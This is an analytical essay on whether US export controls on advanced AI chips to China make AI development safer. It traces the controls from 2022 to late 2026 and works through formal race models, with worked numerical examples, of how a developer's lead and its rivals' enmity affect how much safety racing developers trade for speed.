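# Whether a larger lead makes AI development safer: formal race models and US chip controls on China

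## Chip controls and the argument from a larger lead

In an AI race, developers, or the countries behind them, compete to be first to build a more capable AI system, and any of them may give up some safety to get there sooner. Scholars study these races with race models, which are mathematical games in which each developer chooses how much safety to trade for speed. In one well-known model, a developer gives up less safety when it is further ahead.

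That result bears on current US policy. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. If the restrictions keep American developers further ahead, and if developers who are further ahead take more care, then the restrictions should make a disaster less likely. This argument has more steps than it first appears to.

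### The controls, from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, issued the first broad package in October 2022. It covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it reached well beyond US territory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, says the package drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 by barring exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were for a company headquartered in China or Macau. Other Biden-era rules changed the performance thresholds at which a chip needs a licence, and added chipmaking tools and many Chinese firms to the control lists. The AI Diffusion Rule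 of January 2025 went furthest, requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide.

The Trump administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a chip that the American designer Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. The largest loosening came on 9 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China, with a 25% fee on all sales. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) reports the accusation that he was "selling out" national security. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* describes the rule that BIS published in January 2026 to implement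 the decision. BIS would now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips passed through the country.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government wanted its technology companies to use Chinese processors. For much of 2026, it restricted imports of H200s that the US had agreed to sell. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that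 the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express.

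The US tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. In the same week BIS issued a rule on remote access. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The October 2023 rule did not expressly forbid this, though National Law Review notes that BIS now maintains it always did. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil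 and Thailand now need licences too, because buyers there might pass them on, though American-owned customers are exempt. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

The president of Tencent said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Washington still permits licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China, at least on paper, and bars the company's two newer and stronger generations, Blackwell and Rubin. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

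### What a race model is

The players in a race model are AI developers, usually two or more. Each has a capability, which is how far its work has progressed. The player with the highest capability is the leader, any player behind it is a laggard, and the lead, Δ, is the gap between the leader and the next player. Each player chooses a safety level, s, which is the chance, from 0 to 1, that its finished system causes no disaster. A disaster is an outcome that harms all the players, such as loss of control over an AI system. Corner-cutting is choosing a lower s to gain speed or performance, and the safety-performance trade-off is the extent to which greater safety reduces speed or capability. Enmity, e, is how bad a player considers a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 a player does not mind losing to a rival whose system is safe, and at e = 1 it minds that as much as a disaster.

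As a simple example, suppose two cooks want the same pitch in a wooden market hall. Whoever lights a stove first keeps the pitch for the day, and the other packs up without lighting one. Checking the gas line takes ten minutes. A checked stove is always safe (s = 1), while an unchecked stove sets fire to the hall one time in five (s = 0.8), destroying both cooks' stock. Each cook values their own safe win at 1, a fire at 0 and the rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e = 0.5. One cook, Ana, is five minutes ahead of the other, Ben. The table shows each cook's expected payoff.

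| | Ben checks | Ben skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana lights first: Ana 1, Ben 0.5 | Ben lights first: Ana 0.4, Ben 0.8 |
| **Ana skips the check** | Ana lights first: Ana 0.8, Ben 0.4 | Ana lights first: Ana 0.8, Ben 0.4 |

If both plan to check, Ben does better by skipping, because he saves ten minutes, overtakes Ana and raises his expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. Ana can work this out, and if Ben skips, she does better by skipping too (0.8 rather than 0.4). Once she skips, Ben cannot catch her and nothing he does changes the result. Both skipping is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The hall burns one day in five, even though both cooks would be better off if both checked.

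With a fifteen-minute lead, Ana can check her line and still light first whatever Ben does, so she checks, and the risk of fire falls from one in five to zero. This result also depends on how long the check takes and on the value of e. If the check took twenty minutes, a fifteen-minute lead would leave her as exposed as before. If e were 0.1, Ben would rather lose to a checked stove (0.9) than win with an unchecked one (0.8), and both checking would be an equilibrium even if Ana were only five minutes ahead.

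### The argument in six premises

The story of the cooks comes out well for Ana's lead because it settles a number of things in advance. The day has one prize, and the first stove lit takes it. Each cook can see how far along the other is. Ana works alone. She gains nothing by lighting earlier than she has to, so spare minutes go to the gas line, and Ben, once beaten, goes home quietly. Carried over to the United States and China, each of these becomes a claim about the world that could be false:

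1. Chip denial lengthens the US lead. (Chip denial is the use of US export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the tools to make them, from Chinese developers.)
2. Finishing first brings a decisive prize: there is a finish line, a point at which the first racer to arrive gains a lasting advantage and the race ends.
3. The racers can see the gap between them.
4. The United States decides as one racer, although several competing laboratories do the work.
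5. A leader that is further ahead spends the extra room on safety.
6. The laggard's reaction to falling behind adds no comparable risk.

Therefore, chip denial lowers the risk of disaster.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, the controls cost money and lose goodwill while leaving the risk roughly unchanged. If the fourth is false, the lead over China may be real but make development no safer. Ana's fifteen-minute lead over Ben no longer gives her time to check the gas if another cook who wants the same pitch is one minute behind her. A real lead may also fail to help if the third premise is false, since a leader that cannot tell how far ahead it is has little reason to relax. A false sixth premise is worse because chip denial could then raise the risk it was meant to lower, just as Ben might light an unchecked stove in the car park.

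The second premise, that the race has a decisive prize, underlies both the danger and the remedy. Without such a prize, the racers have much less reason to cut corners, and a lead protects nothing in particular.

### Who argues this way

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, is among the best-known advocates of denying chips to China who also worry about disaster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched the performance of o1, a recent model from the American laboratory OpenAI. Amodei responded with an essay calling for tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib (2025) report in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that he considered r1 to be on the same curve of progress as everyone else's models, and what one should expect from a follower catching up. A few months later Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's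 founders, argued for premise 1, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute" (quoted in The Cairo Review). The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, has also credited the controls with slowing the growth of Chinese chipmaking. This supports premise 1 only indirectly, because chips are just one of the inputs to AI models.

Amodei explained more clearly what the lead would be for in an essay published in late 2024. In the passage that The Cairo Review reproduces, he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to take the bargain than to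 compete. The passage contains premises 1 and 2 almost word for word, but not premise 5. In it, the lead is used for military strength and bargaining power, and a reader who wants it used for slower and more careful development has to add that step from the race models.

By the same account, Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". That warning is compatible with his later position if a race is dangerous mainly when it is close, but the two are hard to reconcile if denying China chips helps create the race.

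The official case for the controls is different. BIS wrote the November 2026 rule to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The press release from BIS (2026) makes a similar case and does not mention how carefully American laboratories build their own systems. This military case depends on the first premise, or something near it, and on Chinese access to computing power being dangerous in itself. It does not depend on premise 5, so if American developers used their whole lead to go faster, the safety argument would collapse but the military case would be unaffected.

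The safety argument can also hold if the military case fails. The Cairo Review disputes the military case on the ground that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Even if that is right, a civilian laboratory in a hurry can cause a disaster just as a military one can. I suspect people conflate the two arguments because the prize in premise 2 is so often a military one.

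### Who rejects it

Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, deny that there is a race. They argue that two-party races are usually over something that only one party can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are the reverse. OpenAI can exclude Chinese users, and has done so, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models without leaving less for others. Babic and Wong think AI development is more like a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, in which everyone hunts the stag or everyone hunts rabbits, and the first is better for all. This is a good objection to premise 2 if the prize is the use of AI models in medicine or commerce. It is weaker if the prize is military dominance, which advocates of chip denial mostly have in mind and which two countries cannot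 both have over each other. Cooperation can also fail in a stag hunt, because a hunter who doubts his partner has good reason to go after a rabbit.

The objections in The Cairo Review are more about what China would do. The essay argues that nobody will know exactly when a company has built AI that confers a decisive advantage, and that a government may act merely because it believes its rival is close. It might attack data centres or, in Beijing's case, move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. This counts against premises 3 and 6 together. The essay also argues that the controls block an international safety regime, which could not work without China. It questions the timing in premise 1 as well, because some supporters of the controls now concede that a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, while Anthropic and OpenAI were suggesting that human-level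 AI might be two or three years off. These are forecasts about how governments behave under pressure, and the essay offers little evidence for them beyond the author's experience. But premise 6 is a forecast of the same kind, and anyone making the safety argument has to defend it.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. Someone who starts nine and a half miles ahead should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race if they can. Goldstein and Salib therefore saw the news that China had drawn close as a reason to cooperate. They put the American lead in early 2025 at about one generation of models, though they argue that cooperation would be right even at parity. They propose that the two countries run a joint laboratory at the frontier, so that neither gets far enough ahead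 to frighten the other into a war.

Goldstein and Salib also consider contests with "momentum", where each further step ahead is worth more than the last. This might happen if AI systems sped up the growth that pays for better AI systems. They argue that in such a contest, it is rational to race harder the more one is already winning, which is nearly the opposite of premise 5. The two conflict because Goldstein and Salib weigh winning against losing but leave out the chance that the winner's own system goes wrong, which is what makes Ana stop to check her gas line. When that risk is counted too, what a leader does with a longer lead depends on whether another step ahead is worth more to it than another step towards safety.

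## How a lead lets the leader keep its safety level up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each developer weighs the value of finishing first against the chance that its own system goes wrong. Premise 5, that a leader uses a larger lead to put more into safety, rests on this model. The paper first appeared as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. Economists were still citing it in November 2026.

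### Scores and payoffs

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution (s = 1) scores 0.5 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 that takes none (s = 0).

The payoffs are the same as for the two cooks: a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The expected payoff is therefore s for winning and s(1 − e) for losing, where s is the safety level of whichever team wins. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win (e above 1), but leave them out of the model.

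Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the payoffs only require the disaster to hurt all the teams equally. An accident short of extinction might do that if it led to a complete ban on the technology.

Subtracting s from c puts capability and safety on one scale. One unit of capability is the amount a team gives up by going from no precautions to total safety, so a lead of 0.2 means the leader is ahead by a fifth of that amount. If someone found a way to make AI safe that sacrificed less capability, a lead of the same number of months would count as a larger Δ.

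### From the lead to the safety level

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability. (Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that cannot.) Only the top two teams matter: the leader, with capability c, and the laggard, with capability c − Δ.

If the leader chooses safety level s, its score is c − s. The laggard starts Δ behind, so it can beat that score only with a safety level below s − Δ. For example, if the leader's safety level is 0.5 and its lead is 0.2, the laggard has to go below 0.3.

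Whether it wants to depends on what winning is worth at that level. If the laggard undercuts the leader, it wins, and its expected payoff is its own safety level, which is at best a shade under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore declines to undercut when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives s − se. Cancelling s from both sides leaves se ≤ Δ, and dividing by e gives

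s ≤ Δ/e.

The quantity se is what the laggard would gain by taking the leader's place at the same safety level, and Δ is the extra risk of disaster it would have to accept to overtake the leader. The laggard stays behind as long as Δ is at least as large as se.

The leader wants its safety level s to be as high as possible, because it will own the system. But if s exceeds Δ/e, the laggard wins by building a less safe system. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least e.

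This is the safest of several equilibria. The laggard could also set its safety level so low that it would regret winning, and the leader would then have to cut its own level, to as little as Δ, to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss such threats, and a sensible laggard would have no reason to make one, since it might win and regret it.

The table applies the formula to a race with an enmity of 0.8. The leads are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not anyone's estimates.

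| Lead, Δ | Leader's safety level, s | Chance of disaster | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% | 0.20 |

In the top row, the laggard would have to drop its safety level to 0.05 to win, which would make winning worth 0.05 to it. Losing to a leader at 0.25 is worth the same (a fifth of 0.25), so the laggard has nothing to gain. Each further 0.2 of lead lowers the risk by 25 percentage points until the lead equals the enmity. After that, the leader is as safe as it can be, and denying the laggard more chips doesn't reduce the risk further.

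### How much skimping can achieve

The expected lead depends on a quantity that Armstrong and colleagues call µ. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. A team can gain at most one unit of score by dropping all its precautions, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, two teams are on average 3.3 units apart, and skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins. When µ is 0.1, they are on average 0.03 units apart, and skimping almost entirely determines who wins. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

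Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the risk averaged over all possible leads. For two teams with visible capability and an enmity of 0.8, it gives a 79% chance of disaster when µ is 0.5, 35% when µ is 2 and 8% when µ is 10. They think µ is hard to change because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little advantage.

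The size of µ today depends on what counts as safety. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that testing whether a model can do such things as hack infrastructure would cost a laboratory perhaps $25 million. Training what was then OpenAI's next generation of models would cost $25 billion or more. The tests would therefore add about a thousandth of the training cost, although people at AI laboratories told the author that most of the burden would lie in complexity and personnel. If safety required only these tests, µ would be very high, and almost any lead would be enough for the leader to run them and stay ahead.

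A leader may need a much longer lead if safety means going slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a shared limit on the computing power each may put into research, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. With these timings, a leader that went at the slower pace alone, against a rival at full speed, would need a lead of more than four years to finish first.

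In the model, a longer lead makes the leader safer only while Δ is below e. If safety takes a thousandth of a training run, American laboratories probably already have a long enough lead. If it takes four years, chip denial would have to lengthen the lead by a large part of that time to make much difference. The safety argument for chip denial is therefore strongest for precautions that take months, which a leader would have time for only with a somewhat longer lead.

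### Chip denial as a longer lead

Armstrong and colleagues do not mention chips, and none of the remedies they suggest involves handicapping a rival. Applying their model to chip denial requires treating chips as part of capability. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues do this explicitly in their own model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where the gap between two countries includes computing power, research progress and GDP. The aim of chip denial also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discusses the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would make companies verify that AI chips stay where the US has authorised them to be. It describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the US more time to advance its own.

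In the model, having fewer chips lowers the laggard's c but not the leader's, so the lead, Δ, grows. If nothing else changes, the leader's safety level rises in the same proportion. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and chip denial lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%.

But the controls may well also raise enmity, because the laggard may resent them or take them as a sign of how the leader would behave after winning. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.3 divided by 0.9, or 0.33. The chance of disaster then rises from 60% to 67%, even though the lead is 50% longer than it was.

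These figures are illustrative, but for any leader not already at full safety, chip denial lowers the risk only if Δ grows by a larger proportion than e. In the example, Δ grew by 50% and e by 80%, so the risk rose. The lead would have had to reach 0.36 to keep the risk unchanged. A leader already at full safety gains nothing from a longer lead, and greater enmity can still raise the risk.

Since e cannot go above 1 in this model, the offset depends on how bad relations already are. If e starts at 0.5, it can double, but if it starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 11%, and any denial that lengthens the lead by more than 11% makes the leader safer. People who think Beijing already regards an American victory as close to the worst possible outcome therefore have less reason to worry about provoking Beijing.

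Only the laggard's enmity toward the leader, here Beijing's toward Washington, affects the leader's safety level s. Armstrong and colleagues obscure this by giving all the teams the same enmity, but in their derivation only the laggard compares losing with undercutting the leader on safety. Hostility in Washington could therefore rise a great deal without changing s, as long as the Chinese government thought no worse of a safe American victory.

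Chip denial may raise the laggard's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust and by sharing technologies or discoveries, and chip denial is the opposite of sharing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler wants the controls eased because hostile steps now would hinder a joint pause later. None of these writers measures enmity, and it seems hard to measure. There is also some evidence that selling chips earns little goodwill, since Beijing responded to the offer of H200s by restricting imports of them. Beijing's view of an American victory may depend far more on Taiwan, or on what it expects the winner to do, than on export licences.

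### Sharing the prize instead

Halving e has the same effect on the leader's safety level as doubling Δ. Bova and colleagues extend the model's treatment of e by adding a windfall clause, a promise AI firms make in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes and keeps the rest. The teams may not care about those causes as much as their own profits, so the model also includes a "donation enmity", e_wc, which runs from 0, where a donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

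The clause lowers the payoff from winning and, in most cases, raises the payoff from losing, because the donated part of the prize is worth the same to both. Bova and colleagues show that the teams then behave exactly as they would in the original model with a smaller enmity. The old e is multiplied by a factor λ, where

λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × e_wc),

and the leader's safety level becomes s = Δ/(λe), again up to a maximum of 1. If nobody pledges anything, λ is 1 and the original formula returns. It is also 1 if the teams think that the donations are as bad as a disaster.

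In the top row of the earlier table, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. If the winner must donate half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4, λ is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and effective enmity falls to 0.5. This raises the leader's safety level from 0.25 to 0.40. Chip denial would have to lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.32 to achieve the same. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.32, because its chance of collecting the prize rises from 25% to 40% while the prize's value to it falls only from 1 to 0.8. If the winner must donate five-sixths of the prize, the leader reaches full safety and an expected payoff of 0.67.

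This is typical of Bova and colleagues' results. They find that when capability is visible and the leader is short of full safety, some clause makes every team better off if the donation enmity is 0.5 or less. The more dangerous the race, the worse the causes receiving the donations can be before the leader prefers no clause.

It is hard to get anyone to believe the promise. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that none need fear being the only one to pledge. But they admit that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, and they leave clauses between countries to later research. The offer of shared benefits in Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies would change λ in the same way, but only if Beijing heard and believed the offer while the race was still on.

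### What the formula leaves out

The abstract of Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 journal version adds a caveat missing from the 2013 report, that the results are a guide to policy only if they persist in more realistic models. Four of the model's simplifications are directly relevant to chip denial.

In some race models, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced system is ahead of safety research. In the "pacing" equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. A lead gives the leader time to pause, but the leader takes that time only if disaster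 is likely enough. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the top score always wins, however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets chance affect who wins, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance counts for more. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, so it probably exaggerates the danger of a close race. The last column of the table shows that the laggard's payoff also rises with the leader's lead, because the laggard is certain to lose and would rather lose to a careful winner. Such a laggard would benefit from being denied chips, or from discarding some of its own. No government reasons like this, since a real laggard has some chance of winning and has other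 uses for its chips.

A larger lead still seems to help the leader keep its safety level up when victory is uncertain. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A lead improves its odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory, and a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Their formulas imply that in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a country level with its rival will pause while the rival races only if it considers a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a lead of 0.1 (on their scale, which differs from Armstrong and colleagues') the figure is 4.3, and with a lead of 0.2 it is 1.4. At 0.3 the leader pauses even if it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

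In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so premise 6 holds by assumption. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

Finally, Armstrong and colleagues' model takes each team's capability as given. A laggard that loses access to chips cannot design its own, rent them abroad or copy the leader's work, and the leader cannot invest in getting further ahead. The leader would have no reason to invest anyway, because a team with the top score gains nothing from a wider margin and can use spare capability only to increase safety. Premise 5 is therefore built into the payoffs. The model shows how much safety a given lead allows, but its leader has no other use for that lead. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, because their profits keep rising with their own capability, so every month of pausing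 costs them money.

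## When falling behind makes the laggard take more risks

Premise 6 is that the laggard's reaction to falling behind adds no comparable risk. This is always true in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the loser never switches its system on. But if a losing developer can also cause a disaster, a longer lead may make the leader more careful and the laggard less careful. Chip denial would then lower the overall risk only if the leader's added care reduced it by more than the laggard's reaction increased it.

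### Which racers can cause the disaster

The laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be dangerous if it ever ran its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when the higher score always wins, the laggard chooses a safety level of (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.8, the leader is perfectly safe, while the laggard's safety level is 0.2, so running its system would carry an 80% chance of disaster.

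Emery-Xu and colleagues then define the safety of the whole race as γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, where γ runs from 0.5 (both count equally) to 1 (only the winner counts). The more the loser counts, the higher the risk of disaster, for two reasons. First, each racer gets less of the benefit of its own care. When neither knows its own capability, a racer short of full safety chooses γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) times the safety level it would choose if only the winner counted, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, it chooses 55% of that level. Second, the loser is usually the less capable racer and has often cut corners in the hope of winning.

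How much this matters depends on whether the winner can stop the loser. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leader and a follower six months behind it, each of which can cause a catastrophe. In one version, the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other's programme. In the other, each country carries on until it builds such AI itself, so a careful leader prevents only its own accidents. If both countries first pause for 24 months while continuing their safety research, the chance of a catastrophe is 7% in the first version and 79% in the second. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration and assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

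Chip denial might still help in such a world by keeping the laggard's systems weak. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms scaling up a dangerous technology, ties the risk to the most advanced system but raises the possibility that a second firm near the frontier matters almost as much. If so, pushing that firm back would reduce the risk directly. The laggard's safety level also rises with the lead in Emery-Xu and colleagues' limiting case, because a laggard with no hope of winning has no reason to hurry, though one that still has some hope may behave differently.

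### A race in which the laggard can gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing over many periods for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge, and knows both its own level and its rival's. After each period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance, α, of moving up one level, so a laggard can catch up by luck.

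In every period, each state chooses to wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 2, for example, can deploy the level-2 version, with a chance δ0 of causing a disaster, or the level-1 version, with a smaller chance δ1. A state at level 1 can build only the level-1 version, which is at the limit of its knowledge, so its chance of disaster is δ0. The level-1 version is therefore more dangerous when a laggard at level 1 deploys it than when a leader at level 2 does. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

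An attempt can also end in neither victory nor disaster, in which case the race continues. The chance of this is σ1 for the level-1 version and σ2, which is smaller, for the level-2 version. The chance that one attempt with the level-1 version ends the race is therefore 1 − σ1, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance". If the chance of disaster stays fixed, higher low-tech performance means a better chance of victory.

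When both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt produces neither a win nor a disaster. If the versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, which are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs minus 1. When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest overall chance of disaster, so their results assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium.

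### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Proposition 2 of the paper compares two starting points. In a gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In a tie, both are at level 2. Which is more likely to end in disaster depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ1):

- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, neither carries any risk, because both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.
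- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than a second threshold, τ, a tie is riskier.
- If it is above τ, a gap is riskier.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where δ1 is low, δ0 is in a middle range, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. They also find a similar pattern numerically over a wide range of other values.

The lower threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose two tied states are both waiting. Each has an even chance of losing, so each expects a payoff of −e/2. If one of them tries the safer version once, it settles the race with probability 1 − σ1 and escapes that expected loss, but it runs a risk δ1 of a disaster. Trying is worthwhile when

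(1 − σ1) × e/2 > δ1,

which is the same as e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1. Above this point, tied states stop waiting and deploy the safer version. A laggard holds out for longer because its only version carries the larger risk, δ0. It starts to gamble when losing is bad enough, and its technology good enough, to make that risk worth taking.

The paper illustrates the proposition with δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. If low-tech performance is 0.14, each attempt by the laggard has an 11% chance of disaster, a 3% chance of victory and an 86% chance of leaving the race unsettled. An attempt that settles the race is worth −0.79 to the laggard on average, since there are 11 disasters for every 3 victories. The laggard takes the risk at an enmity of 0.9, where holding back is worth about −0.88, but waits at an enmity of 0.5, where holding back is worth about −0.52.

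The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated by solving the model with these parameters. Stafford and colleagues' own chart shows which starting point is riskier, but not by how much.

| Enmity, e | e(1 − σ1) | Laggard's choice in a gap | Chance of disaster from a gap | Chance of disaster from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
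| 0.9 | 0.126 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

The gap is slightly safer than the tie in the middle row but six times as dangerous in the bottom row. In the middle row, one state usually settles the race with the safer version, which ends in disaster one time in 14 whether one state is trying or both are. At enmities around 0.15, the leader in a gap also waits, and the gap is about half as risky as the tie. In the bottom row, the laggard makes its own attempts, and each is eleven times as likely to end in disaster as one of the leader's.

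Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut a corner if they might well be caught, and a runner far behind gives up. But a runner only some way behind can still win, but only if he cuts the corner.

A leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. The main pattern holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when more states join the race. But it depends on the assumption that a state that is behind can still win. The model also implies that making a technology slightly safer can raise the overall risk, because states are tempted to deploy it sooner.

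### What this means for chip denial

Stafford and colleagues cite the US-China contest over semiconductors as a reason to study such races, and they count computer hardware among the factors that determine what a state can deploy. But their model doesn't put a price on computing power, and progress in it doesn't depend on chips, so their results apply to chip denial only by analogy.

In that analogy, a laggard can be level with the leader, near enough to gamble, or too far back to gamble. Chip denial moves it away from the leader, and the risk can rise before it falls. With the parameters above and an enmity of 0.9, knocking a level rival back by one step raises the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%. If the laggard's technology then gets worse, it eventually stops gambling. This happens when low-tech performance falls below about 0.125, and at 0.12 the chance of disaster is back to about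 8%. (The model lowers the performance of the leader's safer version too, which chip denial would not do.)

On these numbers, severe chip denial does no better than parity, and mild chip denial does much worse. But the model makes chip denial look worse than it is, because the leader in the example already uses the safer of its two versions, so a longer lead cannot make it much more careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model makes chip denial look better than it is, because it treats the laggard as harmless. In reality, chip denial may make the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless, and neither model can show which effect is larger.

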